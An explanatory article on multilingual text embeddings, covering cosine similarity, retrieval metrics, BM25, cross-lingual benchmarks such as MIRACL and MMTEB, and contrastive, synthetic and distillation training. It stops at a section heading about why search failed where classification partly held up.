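# Multilingual text embeddings: how well AI systems search and classify in languages other than English

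## What is a text embedding, and how can it be used to search across languages?

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vector's length, commonly 768 or 1,024 numbers according to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), is the same whether the text is a three-word search or a report of many pages. Comparing two vectors takes only a little arithmetic, so software can sort or search very large collections by meaning. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses into three categories: measuring how similar two texts are, finding texts relevant to a query, and using a text's embedding as input to another program, such as a classifier.

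In AI products, embeddings mostly work in a search step that the user never sees. A help page may use them to match a customer's question with an article. A chatbot that answers from a company's files typically relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches a few passages related to the question and the software adds them to the language model's input before it writes an answer. The model can then use recent or private facts without any change to its parameters, provided the search fetches the right passages. RAG can also serve as a memory. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) describes a search over 22,329 chunks of chat history from the messaging app LINE, using embeddings from OpenAI. Developers can buy embeddings from an online service instead of running an embedding model themselves. Kamalloo, Zhang and colleagues (2023),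 in *Evaluating Embedding APIs for Information Retrieval*, compared three such services and found that a call took up to about 400 milliseconds.

Developers built most of the early embedding models for English. In early 2024, *M3-Embedding* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) still described the existing models as mostly English-only, "leaving few viable options for the other languages". The paper's own model, BGE-M3, covers more than 100 languages and is meant to place them all in one common space, so that a question in one language can match a passage in another.

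### From a question to a list of documents

Suppose someone types "How do I treat a child's fever?" into a search engine with two Swahili passages in its collection. One is "Mtoto mwenye homa anywe maji mengi" (a child with a fever should drink plenty of water). The other is "Treni ya Nairobi huondoka saa mbili asubuhi" (the Nairobi train leaves at eight in the morning).

A tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The backbone, a pretrained language model, then computes one vector for each token. These vectors depend on context, so "treat" gets a different vector next to "fever" than next to "chocolate". A pooling step reduces the vectors to one. As *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains, it either averages them or keeps only the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text.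 Many systems then scale the result to length 1. The BGE-M3 set-up in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), for example, accepts up to 8,192 tokens and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers.

Whoever runs the search engine computes the documents' vectors in the same way, but does so once, in advance, and stores them. They are often kept in a vector database, which is software for storing vectors and finding the ones nearest to a given vector. When a user asks a question, the system computes a vector only for the question.

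The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a query vector *q* and a document vector *d* it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths makes the score depend only on direction. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. The scaling step gives every vector a length of 1 so that the bottom equals 1 and the dot product alone gives the score.

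Now let the vectors have three numbers in place of 1,024, and invent some values: (2, 1, 2) for the question, (2, 2, 1) for the fever passage and (1, −2, 2) for the train passage. Each has length 3, because its squares add up to 9. The arithmetic is then:

- question and fever passage: (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- question and train passage: (2×1 + 1×(−2) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44

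The search engine lists the fever passage first. Ranking documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding is called dense retrieval. It always returns something, so if the collection held only the train passage, that passage would come first.

The formula does not take language into account, so whether the Swahili sentence about fever lands near the English question depends entirely on the model. Models learn to place such texts close together through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart. A model trained on little Swahili may place both passages more or less arbitrarily, in which case they can still be ranked by cosine, but the ranking may not reflect their relevance to the question.

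### How researchers score a search

To test a search engine, researchers run queries for which people have already marked the relevant documents, and look at where those documents appear in the results. Three measures recur in this field:

- **Recall@10** is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first ten results.
- **MRR@10** (mean reciprocal rank) is one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, averaged over all queries. A query with no relevant result in the first ten counts as zero.
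- **nDCG@10** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each relevant document in the first ten a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), adds up the credits and divides by the highest total that any ordering could reach.

If a query has one relevant document and the search engine ranks it second, Recall@10 is 1 because the document is in the top ten. MRR@10 is 1/2. For nDCG@10, the document's credit is 1/log₂3, or about 0.63. This is divided by the best possible credit, 1/log₂2, which is 1, so the score is also about 0.63. If the document were ranked tenth, recall would still be 1, but MRR would be 0.1 and nDCG about 0.29. If it were ranked eleventh, all three would be zero.

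The best measure depends on how the results are used. Recall is informative for RAG, where the language model receives all the retrieved passages together, while MRR is informative when a person opens the first promising link. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that much later testing builds on, uses nDCG@10 as its main score for retrieval. Many papers multiply this score by 100, and some use a cutoff of 20 instead of 10. Definitions of recall also vary slightly. *AfriQA* (2023), a question-answering test for African languages, defines it as the percentage of questions whose answer appears anywhere in the top *k* passages.

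### Keyword search and the language barrier

The older method, and still the usual yardstick, is BM25, a keyword formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. In one common form it reads

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q} w_t\,\frac{f_{t,d}}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the document, *w* is a weight that is larger for rare words, |*d*| is the document's length and *L* is the average length in the collection. The constants *k*₁ and *b* are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents get no advantage merely from being long.

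BM25 needs no training. As *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out, it is also good at exact matches, such as a surname or a product code, which embeddings can miss. But a query word that does not occur in a document adds nothing to that document's score. The fever question shares no word with either Swahili passage, so both score zero and BM25 cannot rank one above the other. BM25 can match text across languages only through names, numbers and shared vocabulary. "Malaria" is spelled the same in English and Swahili, so a question about malaria could find some Swahili passages by luck.

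*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such luck helps. One of its tests pools 240 paragraphs in 12 languages and counts all 12 versions of the right paragraph as relevant. BM25 reached an nDCG@20 of 23.3 out of 100, against 88.1 for BGE-M3's embeddings. Among the 12 versions, BM25 scored the one in the query's language highest 98.8% of the time, so in effect it searched only the twelfth of the pool written in that language.

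Keyword search can work across languages if the queries are translated first, but the loss of accuracy varies greatly with the language. *NeuCLIRBench* (Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues, 2025) tested BM25, a keyword search method, on Chinese, Persian and Russian news. With queries translated by people, it scored 0.391, 0.391 and 0.408 (nDCG@20). With machine translations of the English queries, it scored slightly lower, at 0.365, 0.380 and 0.384. The loss is far larger for Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. In *Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval in Tetun for Ad-Hoc Search* (Araújo, de Jesus and Nunes, 2026), volunteers translated 59 Tetun queries into Portuguese, English and Indonesian, and software translated them back. Keyword search scored 0.74 (nDCG@10) with the original queries. With Google Translate, the best translator overall, the top scores were 0.49 from Portuguese, 0.50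 from English and 0.52 from Indonesian. The test is small and covers only document titles, but it is plausible that translation helps least in the languages that translation software handles worst, which are often languages with few documents of their own.

### Monolingual, cross-lingual and mixed-language retrieval

"Multilingual search" can mean several tasks. In monolingual retrieval, the query and all documents are in the same language, as when a Swahili question searches Swahili pages. In cross-lingual retrieval, the query is in one language and the relevant documents are in another. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025), for example, uses a test called CIRAL, which has English queries and passages in Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba. In mixed-language retrieval, one collection holds documents in several languages, and the engine must rank them all in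 a single list. Research papers often reserve the term "multilingual retrieval" for this last task, while a "multilingual" model is one that accepts text in many languages.

MIRACL (Multilingual Information Retrieval Across a Continuum of Languages), probably the best-known test in the field, measures search within each of 18 languages, although people often describe it as a cross-language test. Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2022, *Making a MIRACL*) hired 31 native speakers to write questions and judge whether Wikipedia passages in the same language were relevant. They produced about 77,000 queries and more than 700,000 judgments. Each question is used to search only the Wikipedia in its own language, so a high MIRACL score for Swahili gives no direct evidence that a model can find a Swahili passage for an English question, or the reverse.

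MIRACL's Swahili collection has about 132,000 passages, while its English one has 32.9 million. Because both the collections and the questions differ between languages, a higher score in one language does not necessarily mean that the model handles that language better. The difference in size also shows why cross-lingual search is useful. The English collection draws on about 120 times as many articles as the Swahili one, and even a perfect Swahili-only search engine would not let a Swahili speaker find those English articles.

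How well a model's performance on one kind of retrieval predicts its performance on another varies by model. NeuCLIRBench allows a fairly clean comparison because it combines the same information needs and news articles in different ways. In the table, the first two columns of scores use the same articles but differ in query language. The last two use the same English queries, first on a machine translation of all the articles into English and then on the Chinese, Persian and Russian originals together. All scores are nDCG@20, and those in the first two columns are averages over the three languages.

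| Model | Monolingual: Chinese, Persian, Russian | Cross-lingual: from English | Monolingual: English translations | Mixed-language: originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.449 | 0.422 | 0.408 | 0.309 |
| e5 Large | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.293 | 0.205 |
| BGE-M3 sparse | 0.317 | 0.061 | 0.326 | 0.054 |

The bottom row is a keyword-like mode of BGE-M3, which adds up learned weights for the tokens that the query and document share. It works within a language but performs far worse across languages, as BM25 does without translation. Qwen3 8B, the largest of the four models, loses almost nothing in either comparison. The smaller Qwen3 0.6B loses a little in the cross-lingual test and about a quarter of its score in the mixed one. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that mixed-language retrieval is noticeably harder for multilingual models, though in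 these figures this is much more true of some models than others. Qwen3 8B's low score in the last column seems to come mostly from the set of queries, since the model does no better on the English translations.

Two versions of one model can score almost the same when searching within a language and very differently when searching across languages. In *MIMO*, Jang, Hong and Lim (2026) trained one version of mmBERT-base on pairs of questions and passages in the same language, and another on pairs in different languages. On ten languages of MIRACL the two scored 37.9 and 37.5, so anyone choosing by MIRACL alone would have picked the first. On six mixed-language tests they averaged 30.9 and 51.3. Those averages may overstate the gap, because four of the six tests count every translation of the right passage as relevant, which favours the second version's training. On the other two, which use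 ordinary news articles, the second version led by 5 and 7 points. Such gaps come from language bias, the tendency of a retriever to rank documents partly by their language and not only by their relevance.

### Sorting texts and matching translations

Developers also use embeddings to classify texts, for example to sort messages into complaints, orders and spam. They leave the embedding model unchanged, compute vectors for labelled messages and train a small classifier on those vectors. In MTEB the classifier is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the vector, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the sum into a probability for each label. The score is usually accuracy, the share of new texts that get the right label. If the model places two languages in the same space, a classifier trained on English messages can also sort Swahili ones. But a good classification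 score does not prove that the languages share a space, because a classifier trained on Swahili examples can do well even if the model places all Swahili texts far from those in other languages.

Bitext mining tests the shared space directly. The task is to match each sentence in one language with its translation in a set of sentences in another. The software embeds every sentence and picks the closest match by cosine similarity. The main score, F1, combines the share of proposed pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs that the method found. Translation developers use the technique to collect training material from the web.

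A model that is good at bitext mining (matching sentences with their translations) is not necessarily good at search, because a translation repeats the content of a sentence, while an answer adds something to the question. In the tests for languages of India in *MMTEB*, the large multilingual successor to MTEB (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), LaBSE scored higher than the much larger GritLM-7B in bitext mining (74.1 vs. 58.4) but lower in retrieval (64.3 vs. 79.5).

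## How is one model trained to represent many languages?

Developers usually build a multilingual embedding model in three stages. They start with a model pretrained on text in many languages, train it on a very large number of loosely matching text pairs, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of higher-quality pairs. The first stage supplies most of the model's knowledge of the languages. In the later stages it learns which texts to treat as matches, and much of what it learns there carries over from one language to another.

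### Pretraining on many languages at once

XLM-R, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, learned from web text in about 100 languages through masked language modelling. The training program hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. This requires no translations or labels. XLM-R became the backbone of many embedding models, and several current models still use its tokenizer, which has one list of about 250,000 tokens for all the languages.

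Pretraining of this kind partly aligns the languages, although the task does not require it. Shared tokens are probably one reason. English and Swahili share the word "malaria", for example, which can enter the model as the same tokens in both languages. To predict the word when it is hidden, the model has to use neighbouring words, such as "mosquito" in English or "mbu" in Swahili. Shared parameters are probably another reason. The same network makes both predictions, and it has limited capacity for 100 languages. Representing "mosquito" and "mbu" in similar ways uses less of that capacity than learning everything separately for each language.

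*Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites a test of how well pretraining alone aligns languages. The larger version of XLM-R, with no training on whole sentences, picked the right English translation for 57.3% of sentences in 37 languages. Random guessing would score about 0.1% on the test's largest sets, which have 1,000 sentences. LASER, an older model that learned from translations, reached 84.4%, so the alignment from pretraining alone is substantial but loose.

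Newer backbones are trained on far more text. IBM's *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) describes one trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and then on another 700 billion. The developers added languages during training, and the last stage covered more than 1,800. Only 52 of those languages later had training pairs made specifically for search.

Many of the strongest recent embedding models start instead from a decoder, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 or Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini. A decoder is a language model that writes text by predicting the next token. Each token's vector normally depends only on the text before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an end marker to each text and uses that marker's vector as the embedding. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets every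 token draw on the text on both sides and then averages the token vectors.

Even a good backbone makes a poor embedding model without further training, because predicting tokens does not require it to represent whole texts as vectors that can be usefully compared by cosine similarity. On the multilingual part of MMTEB, Gemini scored 30.6 before embedding training and 68.3 once it was complete.

### Contrastive training

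Contrastive training uses pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question the model also receives passages that do not answer it, known as negatives. The training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. Most of these models use a version of the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, use its plain form:

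$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s(q,d_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *q* is the query, *d*⁺ is the matching document and *d*₁⁻ to *d*ₙ⁻ are the negatives. The function *s* is cosine similarity, and *τ* (tau) is the temperature, a small positive number that the developers choose. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the matching document when picking one from the list. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1.

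Take the question about a child's fever again. Suppose its similarity is 0.8 to the passage that answers it, 0.5 to a passage about preventing malaria and 0.3 to the one about the Nairobi train. With a temperature of 0.1, the three exponents are 8, 5 and 3:

$$p=\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{5}+e^{3}}=\frac{2981}{2981+148+20}\approx0.95,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log p\approx0.055$$

The model already does well on this example, so training on it will change the model little. With a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give the right passage a probability of only 0.43. A low temperature magnifies small differences, which is useful because the similarities that matter are often close together. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.02.

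The loss also makes training push each negative away in proportion to the probability that the model gives it. That probability is 0.047 for the malaria passage and 0.006 for the train passage, so the push on the first is about seven times as strong. Adding a passage that describes the symptoms of fever but not the treatment, with a similarity of 0.75, lowers the probability of the right passage to 0.60 and raises the loss to 0.51, about nine times its previous value. Researchers call such a passage a hard negative. The model learns more from it than from many easy ones because it has to distinguish a passage that is merely about fever from one that answers the question.

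Most negatives take almost no extra work to obtain, because the training program processes pairs in batches and uses every other question's passage as a negative for the current question. Larger batches make the task harder because they supply more of these in-batch negatives. Feng and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 pairs spread over 32 processor cores. Each core held 128 pairs, enough for only 127 negatives per sentence, so the cores shared their vectors to raise the number to 4,095.

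The method treats passages paired with other questions in the batch as wrong answers, but some of them may be right. If a batch contains two questions about fever, for example, either passage might answer both. To avoid such false negatives, Zhang and colleagues leave out any in-batch negative whose similarity exceeds that of the right passage by more than 0.1. Lee and colleagues exclude only exact duplicates of the question or passage, but they also draw each fine-tuning batch from a single dataset, since the model could otherwise dismiss many negatives just for coming from a different kind of task.

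Developers have to search for hard negatives. In *Arctic-Embed 2.0*, Yu, Merrick and colleagues (2024) used an existing embedding model to find the passages that looked most relevant to each question, and kept them as negatives unless they scored too close to the known answer. Earlier work had set the limit at 95% of the answer's score, but Yu and colleagues got better results with a higher limit, which allows harder negatives but risks including more passages that do answer the question. For Gemini Embedding, Lee and colleagues first trained a version without hard negatives, used it to retrieve each question's nearest passages, and had Gemini grade them. The passages with the lowest grades made the best negatives, but adding too many often lowered the search scores. But Feng and colleagues, who trained only on translations, found that hard negatives gave no additional gain.

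### What different kinds of pairs teach

LaBSE, a model that Feng and colleagues built at Google, covers 109 languages. Its training data included six billion translation pairs from the web, with at most 100 million for any one language. LaBSE was trained to pick a sentence's translation from all the sentences in the batch. To make the task harder, the program subtracts a margin of 0.3 from the similarity of the true pair, so the translation has to score well above the alternatives. In a version with a standard vocabulary and no pretraining, the margin raised accuracy on matching sentences in United Nations documents from 66.7% to 86.9%.

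LaBSE needed far fewer translations because it was pretrained. It reached its best results after training on 200 million translation pairs, while a version without pretraining needed a billion and still did slightly worse. LaBSE could also match sentences in more than 30 languages for which Feng and colleagues had collected no text, with an average accuracy of 60.5%. They suspect that it did best in languages with a close relative in the training data, such as Cantonese (related to Mandarin) and Faroese (related to Icelandic). Some text in these languages may also have entered the data under the wrong label.

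Training a model only on translations does not prepare it for search, because an answer contains information that the question does not. In translation training, the closest match to "How do I treat a child's fever?" would be the same question in Swahili. The training data has no examples in which a passage with new information should rank above a restatement of the query.

LaBSE's results fit this account. On MTEB's English search tests, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 19.0 for LaBSE and 42.0 for MiniLM-L6, a small English model trained on many kinds of pairs. Even GloVe, an older method that averages fixed word vectors, scored 21.6. These models differ in more than their training pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of translations. But LASER2, which was also trained on translations, scored even lower than LaBSE, at 7.9. LaBSE was also weak at judging how similar two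 English sentences were, and Feng and colleagues suspected that translation pairs had biased it towards detecting equal meaning.

To teach relevance, developers need pairs in which one text responds to the other. The web supplies these in large numbers if one accepts rough substitutes for questions and answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings*, describe three models that Microsoft released in 2023, two of them with XLM-R backbones. They trained the models on about a billion pairs, including:

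- section titles and the sections below them, from Wikipedia
- headlines and news articles
- comments and replies from Reddit
- questions and answers from Stack Exchange
- translations, which made up about a sixth of the total.

These text pairs are noisy, because a headline is not a question and many Reddit replies don't answer anything. Researchers call such data weakly supervised, because no person has checked that the two texts match. The second stage of multilingual E5 therefore used about 1.6 million labelled examples, with mined hard negatives. More than four-fifths of these came from English datasets, the largest being MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages marked for relevance. The multilingual search datasets Mr. TyDi and MIRACL together contributed only 90,000. Multilingual E5 thus got most of its language coverage from the noisy pairs and much of its labelled training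 on relevance from English.

Machine translation can extend that training to other languages. For example, software can translate the questions and passages of an English search dataset into Swahili, and the labels matching questions to answers remain valid. Pairing the English question with the Swahili passage also creates an example of cross-lingual search. However, the topics remain those that English speakers asked about, the wording may not resemble what Swahili speakers type, and the translations are likely to be worst in the languages where the data is most needed.

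Since 2024, developers have increasingly had language models write the training pairs. To train E5-mistral, Wang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT models to list possible search tasks, then to write a query, a relevant document and a hard negative for a given task and language. This produced 500,000 examples in 93 languages. English was the most common, and the 75 languages with the fewest resources got about 1,000 examples each. The backbone was Mistral-7B, a decoder that Wang and colleagues considered insufficiently pretrained in such languages. On MIRACL, E5-mistral beat the large multilingual E5 model in English but trailed it in Telugu, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, which suggests that a modest number of synthetic examples cannot make up for too little pretraining in a language.

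To train Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues took real documents in many languages and used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to write only the queries. For each document, a retrieval model suggested five types of person who might want it. Qwen3-32B chose one of them, along with a type of question and a level of difficulty, and wrote a query from that person's point of view. Together with other kinds of pairs, such as translations, this produced about 150 million synthetic examples. For fine-tuning, they kept about 12 million pairs whose two texts had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and added about 7 million labelled examples.

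Language models can also clean data that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues used Gemini to remove faulty examples from the MIRACL training sets. A model trained on the filtered sets averaged 63.7 across 18 languages, compared with 59.8 for one trained on the unfiltered sets.

### Instructions and distillation

Mixing these kinds of pairs creates a conflict. In a translation task, the top result for the fever question should be its Swahili version, but in a search task it should be the Swahili answer. Many recent models resolve this with an instruction, a short description of the task that the software places before the query. The instruction becomes part of the input, so the same question gets one vector for finding translations and another for finding answers. E5-mistral and Qwen3 Embedding don't add instructions to documents, so a search engine can still compute each document's vector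 once and store it.

Models trained with instructions describing the task may do worse without them. To reduce this dependence, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, randomly left out the instructions while training Google's newer embedding model, which also accepts images, sound and video.

Distillation deals with a different weakness, the crudeness of the labels. In ordinary contrastive training one passage is right and all the others are equally wrong. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) scores the same passages, and the smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The loss in *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* is, for one query,

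$$\mathcal{L}_{KD}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_t(d_j)\,\log P_s(d_j)$$

where *P*ₜ and *P*ₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to passage *d*ⱼ, and *m* is the number of passages. The formula for each probability is the same kind of fraction as in InfoNCE. Suppose the teacher gives the malaria passage a probability of 0.25, because it contains some advice on fever, while the student gives it 0.05. InfoNCE would push the passage further from the question. Distillation pulls it closer.

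The teacher may be a larger embedding model or a cross-encoder, which reads the question and passage together and is too slow to search a whole collection. Multilingual E5 learned partly from a cross-encoder. IBM's team used two embedding models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one for English batches and one for other languages, to teach a model with 311 million parameters. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* reports that the smaller model averaged 55.8 on multilingual search tests after contrastive training and 61.2 after distillation. On MIRACL the gain was larger, from 49.6 to 60.0. Some of the gain may come from the mined hard negatives the team used in the distillation stage.

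### Harrier, a recipe from 2026

Microsoft's Harrier combines nearly all of these methods. Microsoft (2026) describes it as a continuation of multilingual E5 and E5-mistral, and the team includes some of the same researchers. It comes in three sizes, with 270 million, 600 million and 27 billion parameters, and the largest led the multilingual MTEB leaderboard in April 2026.

All three models start from multilingual decoders. The smallest uses Gemma 3, according to Hugging Face's *harrier embedding oss 270m*. The tags on Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1-27b* and *harrier-oss-v1-0.6b* suggest that the largest also uses Gemma 3 and the middle one uses Qwen3. Microsoft's product page, *harrier-oss-v1*, lists only Qwen3 for the whole family, which is probably a simplification.

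Microsoft's team collected multilingual text pairs from several sources and had GPT-5 generate more. The first stage of contrastive training had over two billion weakly supervised examples, about twice as many as multilingual E5 had. Fine-tuning had over ten million better examples, at least six times as many as for multilingual E5. Language models acting as rerankers filtered out noisy pairs and supplied training signals, and other language models rewrote some of the texts. The team then trained its flagship model and used it as a teacher for smaller ones.

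Users of Harrier are supposed to put a one-sentence instruction before each query but not before documents. Results get worse without the instruction, according to Microsoft's model description, *harrier-oss-v1*. Ready-made instructions cover web search, sentence similarity and bitext mining.

Microsoft reports that larger datasets brought consistent improvements in both stages, but gives no figures for these improvements or for the contribution of GPT-5's data. The most useful evidence on what each part of the training adds comes from ablations by Google and Alibaba. In these experiments, researchers leave out or change one part of the training and compare the results.

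### What English-only fine-tuning and synthetic data add

Lee and colleagues tested how much a model can learn about other languages from English fine-tuning. They started with a version of Gemini that had completed a first round of contrastive training on titles and passages from a billion-scale web corpus, then fine-tuned copies of it on different mixtures of data. One was entirely in English and covered varied tasks, another contained only multilingual search data, and a third contained only searches for computer code.

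The table's first column shows the average score over the tasks in the multilingual part of MMTEB. The other two columns show results on tests that use questions in other languages to find English passages. XOR-Retrieve covers seven languages and is scored by how often the answer appears in the first 5,000 tokens of retrieved text. XTREME-UP covers 20 underserved languages, mostly from India, and is scored by MRR@10, multiplied here by 100.

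| Fine-tuning data | MMTEB, multilingual | XOR-Retrieve | XTREME-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round only) | 48.9 | 76.6 | 21.2 |
| English, varied tasks | 66.8 | 85.7 | 49.3 |
| Multilingual, search only | 58.2 | 89.0 | 65.1 |
| Code, search only | 60.2 | 82.2 | 34.7 |
| Finished model | 68.3 | 90.4 | 64.3 |

On MMTEB, fine-tuning on English data alone achieved about 92% of the improvement between the first round and the finished model. On XTREME-UP, it achieved about 65%, and the multilingual mixture did far better. English data therefore seems to provide most of the improvement on a broad average, while languages with little data benefit much more from multilingual examples.

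Lee and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks matters more than the variety of languages in fine-tuning. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the English and multilingual mixtures differ in both. MMTEB includes classification and other tasks that the multilingual mixture did not cover, so that mixture's low MMTEB score may have little to do with language. A multilingual mixture with equally varied tasks would have been a fairer comparison. The result for code is perhaps more informative, since fine-tuning on code searches alone raised the MMTEB score by 11 points. Much of what a model gains at this stage must therefore be a general skill in comparing texts that does not depend on the language of the examples.

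Only the last stage of training, fine-tuning, was English-only. Gemini had already learned many languages in pretraining, and the same fine-tuning would presumably transfer less to other languages from a weaker base model. XOR-Retrieve and XTREME-UP also favour English training, since all their passages are in English.

Training longer on a few languages can harm performance in others. Yu and colleagues saved copies of their medium-sized model during contrastive training on mostly European languages and tested them on MIRACL. Between step 8,000 and step 130,000, scores fell by 13.3% in Chinese, 6.9% in Japanese and 5.9% in Korean. French fell by 2.9%, although it made up 13.8% of the data. English scores, measured after the copies had been fine-tuned, rose by 3.1%. But distant languages do not necessarily compete with each other. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues found that adding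 Chinese pairs to English ones raised English search scores more than adding German or Spanish pairs did. The Chinese pairs came from a different kind of source, and the researchers suspect that data quality mattered more than language.

The main evidence on multilingual synthetic data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who retrained the smallest Qwen3 Embedding model in several ways. The model scored 64.3 on MMTEB with the full recipe, 61.2 without synthetic data, and 58.5 with only synthetic data. Synthetic pairs added about 3 points but did not replace labelled ones. Their true contribution may be smaller, because the full recipe also merges the parameters of several saved versions of the model, and the model scored 62.6 without this step. If the version without synthetic data also skipped merging, synthetic data added only 1.4 points.

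Gains are larger when the synthetic data closely resembles the test. Lee and colleagues had Gemini write English examples for sorting reviews and judging sentiment, and the average on four similar classification tests rose from 57.6 to 75.2. When Shanbhogue and colleagues added synthetic data for code search, the average on three code tests rose from 73.0 to 86.3. Neither experiment measured the effect on languages other than English.

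Zhang and colleagues argue that synthetic data is especially useful for low-resource languages because developers can request pairs in any language. Their ablation does not test this directly, since it does not break results down by language. The model trained with the full recipe scored higher than the version without synthetic data by 5.1 points on the English benchmark, 3.1 on the multilingual one and 3.0 on the Chinese one.

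## How badly did models built for English work in other languages?

English-only embedding models were close to useless for search in South Asian languages when Enevoldsen and colleagues compared them with multilingual models in February 2025. The English-only models did even worse at matching translations, but somewhat better at sorting texts into categories. The same models scored respectably on the best-known benchmarks, which tested search only in English.

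### How English became the default

The large labelled datasets for search, such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions (questions typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia), are in English, and so were the main tests. BEIR, which Thakur and colleagues released in 2021, combines 18 English search datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and news. Researchers used it to test how well a model performs on topics and styles unlike its training data, but only in English.

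MTEB's search tests came from BEIR. The benchmark covered 112 languages, but only 10 of its 58 datasets were multilingual, and Muennighoff and colleagues used those 10 for bitext mining, classification and sentence similarity, not for search. MTEB's leaderboard still became the usual reference for embedding models in general, and according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, people widely cite it whenever a developer releases a new model.

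Anyone who chose a model by its English scores could easily pick the wrong one for another language, such as Hindi. MPNet, a small and popular model, came in an English and a multilingual version. On MTEB's English search tests, the English version scored 43.8 and the multilingual version 35.3. On the South Asian search tests of 2025, the English version scored 12.9 and the multilingual version 57.9. The two versions also had different training data, so the gap in English does not show how much multilingual coverage reduces English performance.

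Even the English scores were probably somewhat inflated. When Enevoldsen and colleagues built a new English benchmark without MS MARCO and Natural Questions, the small English models did worse, likely because they had been trained on both datasets.

### The MMTEB comparison

MMTEB began as an open collaboration to fill these gaps. Volunteers, many of them native speakers, contributed more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, or over 1,000 counting those that appear only in bitext mining. They earned points, including four for each new language in a task, and those who reached ten became co-authors. A reviewer checked each task, and the organisers ran two small multilingual models on it to catch scores that looked random, nearly perfect or suspiciously similar. To reduce the computing needed, they cut each large search collection to the 250 highest-ranked documents per query and used at most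 1,000 queries. They then assembled benchmarks for particular groups of languages, leaving out machine-translated datasets and tasks whose results they could predict from the others. The broadest benchmark has 132 tasks. The European one has 74, and the Indic one, which covers South Asian languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, has 23.

The table shows seven models' scores, out of 100, on the Indic benchmark. The last two columns are for clustering, which means grouping texts by topic without labelled examples, and for similarity, which measures how well a model's similarity scores agree with people's.

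| Model | Search | Bitext mining | Classification | Clustering | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 82.6 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 25.6 | 43.9 |
| multilingual-e5-small | 76.8 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| GritLM-7B | 79.5 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 32.7 | 23.0 |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |
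| multilingual-MiniLM-L12 | 48.8 | 15.3 | 57.6 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| all-mpnet-base (English) | 12.9 | 3.7 | 45.2 | 4.0 | −2.5 |

The English model reached about 16% of multilingual-e5-large's score in search and 5% in bitext mining, but 70% in classification. Its similarity scores had essentially no relation to people's judgments. A plain average overstates the English model's performance because 13 of the 23 tasks are classification. It averaged 33.6 over all tasks, but 22.6 when each type of task counted equally.

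A model with "multilingual" in its name could also perform poorly. Multilingual-MiniLM-L12 matched few sentences with their translations, and its search score was 34 points lower than multilingual-e5-large's.

### Why search collapsed and classification partly survived

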